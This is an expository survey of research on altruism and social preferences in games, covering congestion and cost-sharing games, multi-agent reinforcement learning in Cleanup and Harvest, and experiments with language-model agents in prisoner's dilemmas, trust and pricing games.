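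In cost-sharing games, users split the fixed price of a resource, so each added user lowers everyone's share. Suppose ten players with r = 0.5 can use a facility that costs 1 or one that costs 20. If they all share the expensive one, each pays 2. A player who switches alone saves 1 but makes the other nine pay 2 more in total, and weighting that increase by r cancels the saving. The players can therefore stay at 20 times the minimum cost. Selfish players can do no worse than 10 times the minimum, while the limit for n altruists is n/(1 − r) times the minimum.

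Utility games model problems such as deciding where to open facilities. The total payoff depends on which resources the players cover together, with diminishing returns, and each player receives at least what it adds to the total. In Chen and colleagues' example, the total is the number of sites covered. The first player covers site 1 or site 2, and the second covers site 1 or nothing. If the first covers site 1 and the second covers nothing, the total is 1. It would be 2 if the first covered site 2 and the second covered site 1, but neither player can raise the total by switching alone, however altruistic they are. The limit of 2 holds even when players have different altruism weights.

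### Following one network as altruism rises

The price of anarchy measures the worst case across games, so it can rise with altruism even if altruism doesn't raise costs in most of them. Milchtaich points out that the worst cases at two values of r may come from different games, whereas a designer who changes r usually has one game in mind.

The three-player network shows how much the two views can differ when the main-road delay is 1.5 times the load and r is above 0.5. Suppose play starts at one of the eight combinations of routes, chosen at random, and a randomly chosen player can switch at each step. If at least two players start on short routes, everyone ends on short routes. If only one does, the result depends on who gets to switch first, because either player on a long route would switch to a short one, while the player on the short route would switch to a long one. Play ends on the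 long routes a quarter of the time. The average final cost is 10.9, compared with 21 in the worst case and 7.5 for selfish players, who always reach the best outcome. Altruism is still harmful here, but much less on average than in the worst case.

Milchtaich shows that this kind of harm can't occur in networks that satisfy a condition called flow monotonicity, which concerns the routes open to players and not the delays on those routes. Under this condition, every equilibrium without randomization maximizes the game's potential. Raising r gives the total payoff more weight in that potential, so the new equilibria can't have a lower total payoff than those they replace.

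### When only some drivers are altruists

Unequal concern can lead to a worse worst case than either selfishness or uniform altruism does. In atomic games with linear delays, Bilò shows that total delay in the worst equilibrium can be up to 17/3 (about 5.7) times the minimum when players care fully about some people and not at all about others. If each player is either selfish or fully altruistic towards everyone, his upper bound is 4, but he has no example that reaches it.

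In nonatomic games, the delay a driver adds for others is the slope of the road's delay function multiplied by the traffic on the road. A fully altruistic driver counts this added delay as well as its own. If all drivers do so, every equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay. But altruists can make traffic worse when they share the roads with selfish drivers. Brown (2020) measures how much worse in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*.

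Brown's worst case needs only three parallel roads. One unit of traffic has to cross, and half of it cannot use the third road.

| Road | Delay | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Everyone |
| 2 | 2 × traffic | Everyone |
| 3 | 1 | Only the unrestricted half |

If everyone is selfish, the restricted half takes road 2 and the unrestricted half takes road 3. Every driver has a delay of 1, which is also the best possible result.

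Suppose the restricted drivers become full altruists. They count a cost of 4 × traffic on road 2. When half the traffic uses road 2, that cost is 2, the same as on road 1, so they may switch to road 1. Selfish drivers from road 3 can then replace them on road 2, where the delay is still 1. The altruists' delay has doubled and nobody has gained, so the average delay rises from 1 to 1.5. Both groups are indifferent about these moves, but changing the fixed delays to 1.99 on road 1 and 1.01 on road 3 makes them strictly prefer to switch and barely changes the result.

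Brown calls the worst ratio of total delay with altruists to total delay without them the perversity index. For delays that are polynomials of degree p, on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, it equals

1 + p × (the smaller of the altruistic and selfish shares of traffic).

| Degree of delays | Perversity index with 10% altruists | Perversity index with 50% altruists | Price of anarchy with no altruists |
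|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.15 |

The claim in Brown's title is about these worst cases. When delay rises linearly with traffic, the worst case is worse for a mixed population than for a selfish one if altruists make up between a third and two-thirds of traffic. The range is wider when delay rises more steeply. But the result depends on the altruists having fewer roads to choose from than the selfish drivers. Brown notes that earlier work shows partial altruism never raises total delay if the roads are parallel and open to everyone.

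### When are altruists sure to help?

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) extends that guarantee to larger networks. A series-parallel network is built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Replacing selfish drivers with full altruists never increases total delay on such a network if every driver may use every physically possible route and the delays are polynomials with no negative coefficients.

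In the proof, a small group of altruists becomes selfish. Under these conditions, traffic can only fall on routes that altruists use and rise on routes that selfish drivers use. Altruists have already chosen the routes where an extra driver adds least to total delay, so moving traffic away from those routes can't lower the total.

This argument fails when a route is closed. Suppose two units of traffic make a journey in two stages. Each stage has one road with a fixed delay of 1 and another whose delay equals its traffic. Drivers can also bypass both stages with a delay of 3, but they may not take both fixed-delay roads.

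If everyone is selfish, half the traffic takes the fixed road first and the variable road second, and the other half does the reverse. Each journey takes 2, for a total of 4. If half the traffic becomes altruistic, the selfish drivers can take both variable roads, which still takes them 2. An altruist who joined either variable road would count a cost of 3, the same as for the bypass. If all the altruists take the bypass, the total rises to 5. If the closed route were open, the altruists would take it and the total would stay at 4.

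These conditions are sufficient, so altruists may also help on networks that don't meet them. Still, the conditions suggest that someone who controls a fleet of self-driving cars should check whether other drivers can use roads that the fleet can't.

Hoefer and Skopalik give a fast method for finding the minimum number of altruists needed to make the best outcome an equilibrium in atomic games where everyone chooses one resource from the same list. But on series-parallel networks with atomic players, finding this number is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within any fixed factor. Even when everyone is fully altruistic and delays are linear, inferior equilibria can exist if players have different options.

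### Learning vehicles on shared roads

Researchers have begun to test these ideas with reinforcement learning. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) adds social rewards based on marginal costs, which also guide Brown's altruists. Its test network has a short route on which vehicles must give way and a slightly longer one on which they have priority. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) argues that fleets sharing the roads with people also need social awareness.

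*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) compares several rewards for autonomous vehicles in traffic with simulated human drivers. Selfish and "social" vehicles had similar effects on route choice. Altruistic vehicles used the most popular route less and the less favourable ones more. Some of the human drivers changed routes in response, as the selfish drivers do in Brown's example. Malicious vehicles, which were rewarded only for lengthening human journeys, used the longest route more than any other type, since their own delay didn't affect their reward.

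## What happens when deep reinforcement learners are given social preferences?

The simulated vehicles chose from a handful of routes. In most experiments on social preferences, deep reinforcement learners instead control characters in small video games, where cooperating takes many moves that the agents have to discover themselves. A preference can then make good behaviour easier or harder to learn, an effect that the modified game doesn't capture.

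### Three test games

Most of this work uses versions of the Cleanup and Harvest games that Hughes and colleagues set up in 2018. In both games, an apple is worth 1 point, and agents can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from earlier, each episode starts with so much waste in the river that no apples grow at all. Cleaning earns no points, so an agent does best by staying in the orchard while others clean. Harvest works like the Commons Harvest game described earlier. An eaten apple grows back with a probability of 0.5% per step if one other apple remains within two squares, 2% if there are two, 5% if there are three or more, and never if there are none. (Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-agent Harvest is a different game.)

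To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues changed the rules to force some agents to cooperate and others to defect, then compared what one more agent would earn by cooperating or by defecting. Their definition of a dilemma is looser than the one used so far. Defecting has to earn more than cooperating when many others cooperate or when few do, but not necessarily in both cases, so stag hunts count too.

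Escape Room is much smaller. In the five-agent version that Mohamed and colleagues use, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever gets −1. If at least three agents pull at once, the door opens and everyone standing at it gets +10. The best total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two stand at the door.

When exactly three agents pull, one who stopped would gain 1 but make the others lose 20, so an altruism weight r above 0.05 keeps it at the lever. But an agent who pulls alone loses 1 and helps nobody, so everyone staying put is an equilibrium however altruistic the agents are, just as hunting hare is in the stag hunt.

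### Changing the reward or the policy update

The learners in these experiments have a policy, which picks actions, and most also have a critic, which predicts future reward. After each action, the learner makes that action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse. The difference between the outcome and the prediction, called the advantage, sets the size of the change.

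Most studies add the social preference to the reward, which also changes what the critic learns to predict. In effect, the agents then play a modified game. To smooth rewards over time, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals:

new total = γλ × old total + latest reward.

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a learner values a reward that comes one step later, and λ sets how fast old rewards fade from the total. Each apple stays in the total for many steps and so counts many times. If an agent adds w times the others' average total to its own reward, its altruism weight is roughly

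r = w / [(n − 1)(1 − γ²λ)].

With five agents, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a weight of w = 0.1 gives r ≈ 0.36. So the weights reported in these papers can look much weaker than they are.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried putting the preference in the policy update. The agent uses its own critic to score how much better than expected things went for each of the other agents, and adds the average score to its own advantage. Its reward and critic stay selfish. This rule doesn't maximize any fixed objective, so we can't predict where such agents should settle by finding the equilibria of a modified game.

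### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with each half of inequity aversion separately. In Cleanup, guilt, the dislike of being ahead, led two of the five agents to clean the river consistently, and the group earned far more than selfish agents did. Envy, the dislike of being behind, didn't help. In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, while envy improved them a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious.

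These results depend on what an agent can do about inequality. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead fastest by cleaning, since this gives the others more apples. In Harvest, the lead depends on a constantly changing layout of apples, so guilt doesn't reliably teach an agent to hold back. An envious agent fines those who have eaten more than it has, and the fine arrives when and where the overharvesting happens. However, the fines destroyed much of what the group gained.

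Inequity aversion also helps with the temporal credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of connecting actions to their delayed effects. The damage from overharvesting or a neglected river appears long after the actions that caused it, but inequality appears immediately, so it can serve as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, which is good evidence for this explanation.

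Their theoretical argument for guilt is weaker. Suppose x of n agents cooperate, and in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c. Guilt with weight b reduces a defector's reward by b(d − c)x/n. Cooperation is better only if bx/n exceeds 1, which is impossible at the weights below 1 that Fehr and Schmidt allow. The best weight in the experiments was 0.05. The running totals may partly make up for this, because a defector loses reward for the same lead over many steps.

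These results concern returns, and they don't show that cooperation would survive a selfish newcomer. The results for guilt suggest that it wouldn't, because guilty agents succeeded only when they made up most of the group, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as "quite exploitable".

### Combining altruism with fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives each of two agents the objective

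[a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ),

applied to the rewards each agent goes on to earn, rather than those it has already collected. (The paper appeared in July 2026 but carries a 2022 conference heading, so the experiments may be older.) At ρ = 1 this is linear altruism, and lower values of ρ add a preference for equality. With the settings chosen for Cleanup, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, returns of 50 each are worth 50 to an agent, but a return of 100 for itself and 0 for its partner is worth only 0.24. The paper calls a the selfishness coefficient. At 0.3, an agent with the same return as its partner values the partner's gains 2.3 times as much as its own, which is far beyond r = 1.

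The main test was a harder version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. Each type of pair trained ten times.

| Preference of both agents | Total return per episode | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 9 |
| Equal weight on both agents (r = 1) | 180 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 2 |
| Selfish | 120 | 0 |

Selfish pairs, like those with r = 1, ended with one cleaner and one free rider in every run. So with only two agents, cleaning can be worthwhile even for a selfish agent, and the game looks more like Chicken than a prisoner's dilemma. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs under the combined preference and in three under inequity aversion.

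The two coefficients had different effects when varied separately. As the weight on self, a, fell from 0.9 to 0.1, with ρ at 0.6, the pair cleaned more and shared the cleaning more evenly. At the lowest weights, though, both the rewards and the work became highly unequal. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2, with a at 0.3, barely changed total cleaning but spread the work and the apples more evenly.

In Harvest, altruism mattered more than fairness. Selfish and inequity-averse pairs improved quickly, peaked, and then got worse as training continued. Pairs with the combined preference improved more slowly but steadily, ending with a total of 720 per episode, compared with 490 for selfish pairs and 430 for inequity-averse ones. The late decline was smaller when agents put less weight on themselves. In groups of five, fairness made no clear difference until ρ reached −10, and even then some decline remained.

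A late decline is one of the few signs in these studies of whether learning keeps its gains, but the main Harvest comparison used only one random seed, meaning one set of random starting conditions. The ten Cleanup runs show a higher return but not more repeatable results. The standard deviation between runs was 60 for the combined preference, compared with 20 for equal weights and 30 for selfish pairs.

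### When agents have to estimate others' rewards

Mohamed and colleagues make altruists estimate what others earn, although a simulation could give them this information directly. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to what it sees happen to others. An agent that has always received a reward of 1 for eating an apple estimates that others also receive 1 when they eat one.

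The researchers compared selfish agents, agents given the others' true rewards, and agents that used estimates of those rewards. They tuned each type on three seeds, favouring settings with high and consistent results, and then trained it from scratch on eight new seeds. In the table, "benevolent" agents value the others' average outcome. Benevolent agents that use estimates have this preference in the policy update, while the other social agents have theirs in the reward. Each cell gives the group's return with a 95% interval, followed by the poorest agent's return in brackets.

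| Learner | Escape Room, 5 agents | Cleanup, 5 agents | Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 ± 0.4 (−0.3) | 248 ± 198 (5) | 211 ± 2 (28) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 ± 0.0 (−1) | 1,530 ± 289 (0) | 657 ± 86 (0.6) |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 ± 3.0 (−1) | 1,286 ± 141 (83) | 416 ± 86 (8.5) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 ± 0.0 (−1) | 964 ± 107 (96) | −1,935 ± 4,576 (−771) |
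| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 ± 0.0 (−1) | 1,353 ± 93 (252) | 271 ± 66 (0.3) |

In Cleanup, benevolent agents using true rewards earned the highest group return but divided it least equally. They split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest agent got nothing. Inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards earned 12% less as a group but shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally. These agents also count what others are about to earn, so they don't treat an agent that has just cleaned the river as far behind. Without this look-ahead, the group's return was about half as high.

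Social preferences made results more repeatable in Cleanup and less repeatable in Harvest. In Cleanup, the interval for selfish agents is almost as large as their mean, whereas for inequity-averse agents with estimates it is 7% of the mean. In Harvest, selfish agents are extremely consistent because they strip the orchard in every run, eating apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average. Benevolent agents with estimates eat theirs at step 195 on average, but the amount they collect varies more between runs.

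Harvest is also the exception to the finding that agents can manage without others' true rewards. Benevolent agents there earned much less when they had to estimate those rewards. The reward model in this game learned from image features built for choosing moves, and the large penalty for being hit by the beam dominated what it learned. But most of the extra apples earned with true rewards went to one agent, which took about 560 of the group's 657.

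A control experiment gives another reason to doubt the Harvest figures. Mohamed and colleagues changed only the scale of each agent's own reward, without adding any concern for others. The group's return rose from 211 to 302, and the poorest agent got 31, more than under any social preference. As with the step sizes discussed earlier, part of an apparent effect of altruism can come from the scale of the reward.

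The collapse of inequity-averse agents with true rewards conflicts with the 2018 result of Hughes and colleagues, who found that envy protected the orchard. In the newer runs, these agents hardly harvested or fired at one another. The interval around the average is very wide, so a few disastrous runs may account for much of the loss. The newer experiment also used seven agents instead of five and a different learning algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a larger group gives each agent more others to fall behind, but they haven't tested this. With nine agents, nearly every type they tested with a social preference collapsed in Harvest, including the benevolent ones.

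The agents' field of view also affects their earnings. When each agent saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares in Cleanup, benevolent agents using estimated rewards still earned about 1,280. The look-ahead had made inequity aversion work with a full view, but with the smaller window, inequity-averse agents that used it earned nothing, even when they knew the true rewards, because their critics misjudged positions seen through another agent's window. Without the look-ahead, inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards earned 573.

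In Escape Room, the same three agents took the loss for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent keep a record of everyone's past returns and discount its own gains when it had been ahead. With this record, inequity-averse agents shared the lever pulling in all eight runs, and the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. But the group's return fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. At that rate, exactly three of five independent agents would pull it only 18% of the time, which matches how often it happened.

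These experiments measure returns and the variation between runs. They don't test whether a selfish agent could profit by joining a trained group.

### Concern for network neighbours only

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) limited each agent's concern to certain neighbours in a social network, with r = 1 towards those neighbours and r = 0 towards everyone else. Groups of 5, 7, 9 or 20 agents played Cleanup and Harvest. The five-agent experiments used five seeds.

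In a star network, one agent at the centre is linked to four others. If agents care about everyone they are linked to, the central agent values all the apples in the orchard equally, while each outer agent values only its own and the central agent's. Cleaning the river is therefore worth most to the central agent. In Cleanup, it became a full-time cleaner in all five runs and collected no apples. In other networks too, at least one of the agents with the most links took on this role.

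The pattern changed with the type of concern:

- When agents cared only about neighbours with whom they formed a triangle of mutual links, all the dedicated cleaners came from inside triangles. Agents outside ate apples and never learned to clean. Which member of a triangle became the cleaner varied between runs.
- When agents cared only about neighbours on the shortest path to the best-connected agent, that agent became a free rider and the others cleaned for it.

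In Harvest, some agents with many links learned to fire at others who ate too much, apparently to protect the apples of those they cared about. This is hard to learn for an agent at the centre of a star network because it also cares about the agent it hits. Each hit lowers its modified payoff by 51, so firing is worthwhile only if it saves more than 51 apples later. The central agent learned to do this in two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another, and the group earned less than in any other network.

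Gao and Ventresca show that an agent's position in the network can determine its role. Learning was also stable in the sense that the same roles often reappeared in new runs. The agents outside the triangles are somewhat like selfish deviators, and they benefited from the others' work throughout training. But they were present from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if such an agent joined a group that had already learned to cooperate.

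### Does some self-interest work better than none?

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) found that full altruists (r = 1) were not the most likely to reach the highest group total in Cleanup, even though every one of them wants it. An agent's credo is the set of weights it puts on its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole group's average reward. The three weights add up to 1. Six agents played in three teams of two, with eight runs for each credo. The table converts four of the credos to r.

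| Weights on self, team and group | r towards a teammate | r towards other agents | Average return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents with r = 0.4 towards everyone earned 33% more than full altruists, and completely selfish agents earned the least. In typical runs, four of the six full altruists cleaned and two picked apples, while at r = 0.4 two cleaned and four picked. Willis and colleagues estimated a range of values for cooperation in a seven-agent version of the game, and 0.4 is at the lower end of that range.

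Incentives alone probably can't explain why full altruists did worse. A full altruist has a reason to move from the river to the orchard if doing so raises the total. But it has to notice the improvement, and Radke and colleagues suggest that this gets harder as more agents share rewards. An agent whose reward includes everyone's apples can't easily tell which of them resulted from its own actions.

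To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose the agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount. An agent's own reward accounts for a fraction 1/[1 + (n − 1)r²] of the variation in what it learns from. With six agents, that fraction is 100% at r = 0, 56% at r = 0.4 and 17% at r = 1. But others' rewards also carry useful information, because a cleaner can learn only from the apples others eat that cleaning is useful. Some intermediate r may therefore give the clearest signal.

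Agents that share rewards can also get rewarded whatever they do. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves a result about how often this happens. If each agent is in a rewarding state 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of an agent's teammates is in one is 10% in a team of two, 34% in a team of five and 61% in a team of ten. The paper presents this as an advantage, since it makes useful actions more likely to be followed by a reward. But the same reward also reaches agents that are doing nothing useful. Researchers call this the lazy-agent problem, and Hughes and colleagues give it as one reason why simply training agents on the group's reward works badly.

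Radke and colleagues hypothesize that credit assignment explains the result in Cleanup, but nobody has tested this directly. Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether full sharing is harmful. In the two-agent Cleanup experiment above, equal weights also did badly, but the preference that did better put even less weight on the agent's own return and added fairness. In the five-agent version described below, full altruists reliably settled on two cleaners and three pickers.

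Radke and colleagues also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams, in which reward sharing led to more cooperation than the incentives would predict. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 5, and a partner was equally likely to come from any team. Cooperating with an outsider cost the team and gained it nothing, so agents who cared only about their team's reward had good reason to defect against outsiders. Almost all of them learned to cooperate with outsiders anyway. Across nine combinations of cost and pairing odds, defecting was the better choice in eight, but team-focused agents still learned to cooperate in five. Deep learners can therefore settle on behaviour that isn't an equilibrium even of the game with shared rewards, so cooperation that persists during training doesn't prove that nobody could gain by defecting.

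### Agents that learn how much to share

If the best r depends on the game and the learning algorithm, agents could try to find it themselves. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) lets each agent adjust its weights on self, team and group every 96,000 steps, while a separate algorithm learns how to act. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) had agents learn how to divide their losses among the group. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its own loss, then tries a small random change to this split for a while. If its results get worse, it shifts its weights in the opposite direction; otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

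This rule comes from an estimate of the price of anarchy. Agents can't calculate its true value while they are learning, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper limit on it from the small region of the game that the agents are currently exploring. When an agent's losses grow, the limit rises, and the agents lower it by changing how they share losses.

The method came close to the best outcome in a traffic game with four drivers. Selfish drivers took 65 minutes each when a shortcut was closed. When it opened, they all used it, and their journeys rose to 80 minutes. Drivers who learned to share losses stayed near 65 minutes even with the shortcut open.

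In Coins, a game for two agents, play was less steady. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, then went back to taking them for a while before cooperating again. During the lapse, both agents shifted their weights back towards their own rewards. Gemp and colleagues saw such swings under various training settings. Average returns clearly improved, so an experimenter who looked only at them could miss that play hadn't settled.

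In five-agent Cleanup, over ten runs, agents that learned how to share earned more than selfish agents, both individually and as a group. They took turns cleaning and picking, so all of them ended with a positive return. Full altruists kept to fixed roles, so their behaviour was more settled than that of the sharing agents, but their outcome was less fair because two agents always cleaned and collected nothing.

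### Spite and selfish newcomers

None of these experiments rewards agents when everyone else does badly. Gemp and colleagues deliberately rule this out by disallowing negative weights, and the weights in Radke and colleagues' mixes and in the altruism–fairness objective cannot be negative either.

The closest substitute for constant spite is envy. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy weight of 5, at which an agent that is behind all four others acts as if it had r = −0.21 towards each of them. Envy this strong protected the orchard in 2018, but inequity-averse agents in the 2026 Harvest runs sometimes ruined one another with fines. Neither result shows what constant spite would do, because an envious agent stops being spiteful once it catches up.

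The experiments also leave out the most direct test of whether cooperation resists a selfish deviator. An experimenter would train a group until it cooperates, hold the other agents' behaviour fixed, and retrain one agent to pursue only its own reward. If that agent earned more by free riding, cooperation would not be an equilibrium in material payoffs. Letting the others learn again would then show whether they get the deviator to cooperate again, tolerate it or stop cooperating themselves. A similar test with brief random changes to the agents' behaviour would measure dynamic stability. Even the eight-seed comparisons don't answer these questions, because each run starts from an untrained network and ends without disturbing the trained agents.

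## Do language-model agents with social preferences settle on steadier play?

The agents in the previous section learned by updating a neural network over many episodes. A language model usually plays with its network fixed. Before each move it receives the rules and the history of play as text, and it can adapt to its opponent only by responding to that text. It has no step size to set, and it loses what it has learned about its opponent when the conversation ends.

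Nobody sets a known altruism weight r for such an agent either. Its social preferences may come from its original training, a line in the prompt, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. "Altruistic" therefore describes a model's behavior or its instructions, and experimenters can only estimate r from its choices.

### Telling a model to be selfish doesn't set r to zero

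Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which five models played copies of themselves. The prompt described an interrogation with penalties of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. They multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling the penalties doesn't change a player's best reply, but it changed how often every model cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied least, between 37% and 45%, and Grok 4.20's varied most, between 27% and 91%.

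Each prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how much higher the cooperation rate was, in percentage points, with the first line than with the second.

| Model | All penalties at most 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

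With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. One possible reason is that a "cooperative" suspect is one who helps the police, but this wouldn't explain why the size of the penalties matters. An experimenter who compared "selfish" and "cooperative" agents without checking what they did could get the comparison backwards.

Personas mostly had the expected effect in an earlier experiment. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) used a trust game in which a sender gives some of its 12 points to a receiver, the gift is tripled, and the receiver chooses how much to return. In the one-round version, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% of its points with a selfish persona and 73% with an unselfish one. Changing the persona affected play at least twice as much as changing the model.

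Neither the selfish nor the unselfish persona reliably made play steadier. Two longer versions of the game differed only in whether a die roll could end them early, yet Claude, as a selfish sender, opened by sending 66% of its points in one and 18% in the other. ChatGPT-4 responded to its partner more consistently with either persona than with none. Even with a persona, its senders reacted to how much they got back at most about a ninth as strongly as human senders did. The chats date from November 2023 to January 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since.

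### Altruistic models in a society of 225 agents

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose repeatedly among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. An agent's payoff rose from 0 in an empty neighbourhood to 1 in a half-full one, then fell to 0.5 in a full one. The prompt mentioned both the agent's own payoff and the total payoff, and the agent decided how to weigh them.

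Societies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3.1 agents always ended with 25 residents in each neighbourhood, which gives everyone a payoff of 1. In the main version, societies of o1-mini or o3-mini agents ended with about 86% of the total payoff from that even split.

The even split is an equilibrium for selfish residents too, since nobody can get more than 1. But there are also worse equilibria. In one, everyone crowds into seven neighbourhoods and gets about 0.86. Nobody gains by leaving, because the first to move to an empty neighbourhood would get 0.04. When o3-mini agents could also post on a public message board, their average payoff and inequality score exactly matched this seven-way split.

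Full altruists would be stuck there as well, because a resident who moved to an empty neighbourhood would lose 0.82, while its 31 former neighbours would gain only 0.62 between them. As in the stag hunt, altruism has to work earlier, by steering play towards the better equilibrium, and very little of it may be enough. In one early choice, a DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 and raised the others' combined payoff by 1.42, which is worthwhile at any r above 0.014. An o1-mini agent gained an extra 0.02 and lowered the others' combined payoff by 1.46.

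These runs can't show whether altruism makes play settle, because Li and colleagues continued each one until 90% of the agents had stayed put for three steps. The study also compares models that differ in more than their concern for others.

### Selfish and moral versions of the same model

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made two versions of GPT-4o. Prompts alone hadn't produced two clearly different types, because GPT-4o cooperated at high rates whether the prompt described it as self-interested or as moral. So the researchers fine-tuned each version on 400 solved examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The "rational" version learned from solutions that maximized its own expected payoff. The "moral" version learned from solutions that maximized

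(1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected opponent + κ × own payoff if the opponent used the same strategy,

with κ = 0.5. This isn't altruism, since the other player's payoff doesn't appear. It is closer to Milchtaich's selfish player whose opponent copies it with probability r.

Pairs of agents then set prices against each other for 300 rounds, with three runs per condition. One prompt emphasized long-run profit and the other undercutting. The one-round equilibrium price is 1.47, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.93. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds and the profit per firm that the demand formula implies at those prices.

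| Pair | Price (profit), long-run prompt | Price (profit), undercutting prompt | Price difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 1.84 (33.2) | 1.53 (24.5) | 0.31 |
| Two rational agents | 1.73 (31.1) | 1.48 (22.4) | 0.25 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 (28.6) | 1.44 (20.7) | 0.20 |

The moral agents' prices varied least within each run and changed least between prompts. These agents earned less than the rational agents under both prompts, but their customers also paid less.

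Steady prices also don't show that play would return to the same point after a disturbance. Lu and colleagues describe the moral agent as reluctant to change its price once it reaches a certain level, and an agent that had stopped responding to its rival would look just as steady. When a moral agent faced a rational one under the long-run prompt, the moral agent's rigid pricing helped the rational agent earn more. The rational agent is also an imperfect selfish baseline, because it always cooperated as first mover in the dilemmas, even when defecting would have been more profitable given its stated beliefs.

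### What happens after a betrayal?

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) deliberately disturbed cooperation between two Gemini Pro agents playing a Cournot game. Each firm's profit is its quantity times (15 − total quantity). Selfish firms produce 5 each at equilibrium, while 3.75 each maximizes joint profit.

Yao and colleagues explain each choice with two weights. One is r, the weight on the other firm's profit, and the other penalizes any gap between the two quantities. If the gap penalty is zero, a firm's choice implies

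r = (15 − 2 × own quantity − other's quantity) / other's quantity.

Applying this formula to the reported quantities gives:

| Stage | Other firm's quantity | Agent's quantity | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Round 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Round 6, forced betrayal | 5.625 | 5 | −0.11 |
| Round 7, forced concession | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Round 9 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
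| Last round | 4.5 | 5.25 | 0 |

A firm with a fixed r of 1 would have responded to the betrayal by cutting its quantity to 1.875, keeping total output at its best level. The agent instead produced 5, more than the selfish best reply of 4.69. Yao and colleagues attribute this to an r of 0 and a gap penalty of 1, but mild spite would explain it equally well, because a single choice can't determine two weights. Either way, the agent's altruism depended on how its partner behaved.

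Cooperation recovered within one round, but only after the experimenters had made the other firm cut its quantity to 2.5. We can't tell whether two agents choosing freely would have returned to cooperation. The agents may also have been following instructions, since the sample cooperative prompt, written for a bidding game, tells agents to match low bids and punish exploitation.

Yao and colleagues also report no betrayal test of selfish agents for comparison. Agents prompted to maximize only the current round's profit converged to the Nash equilibrium. In theory, two selfish firms that best-reply would also recover in this game, since each round halves the deviation.

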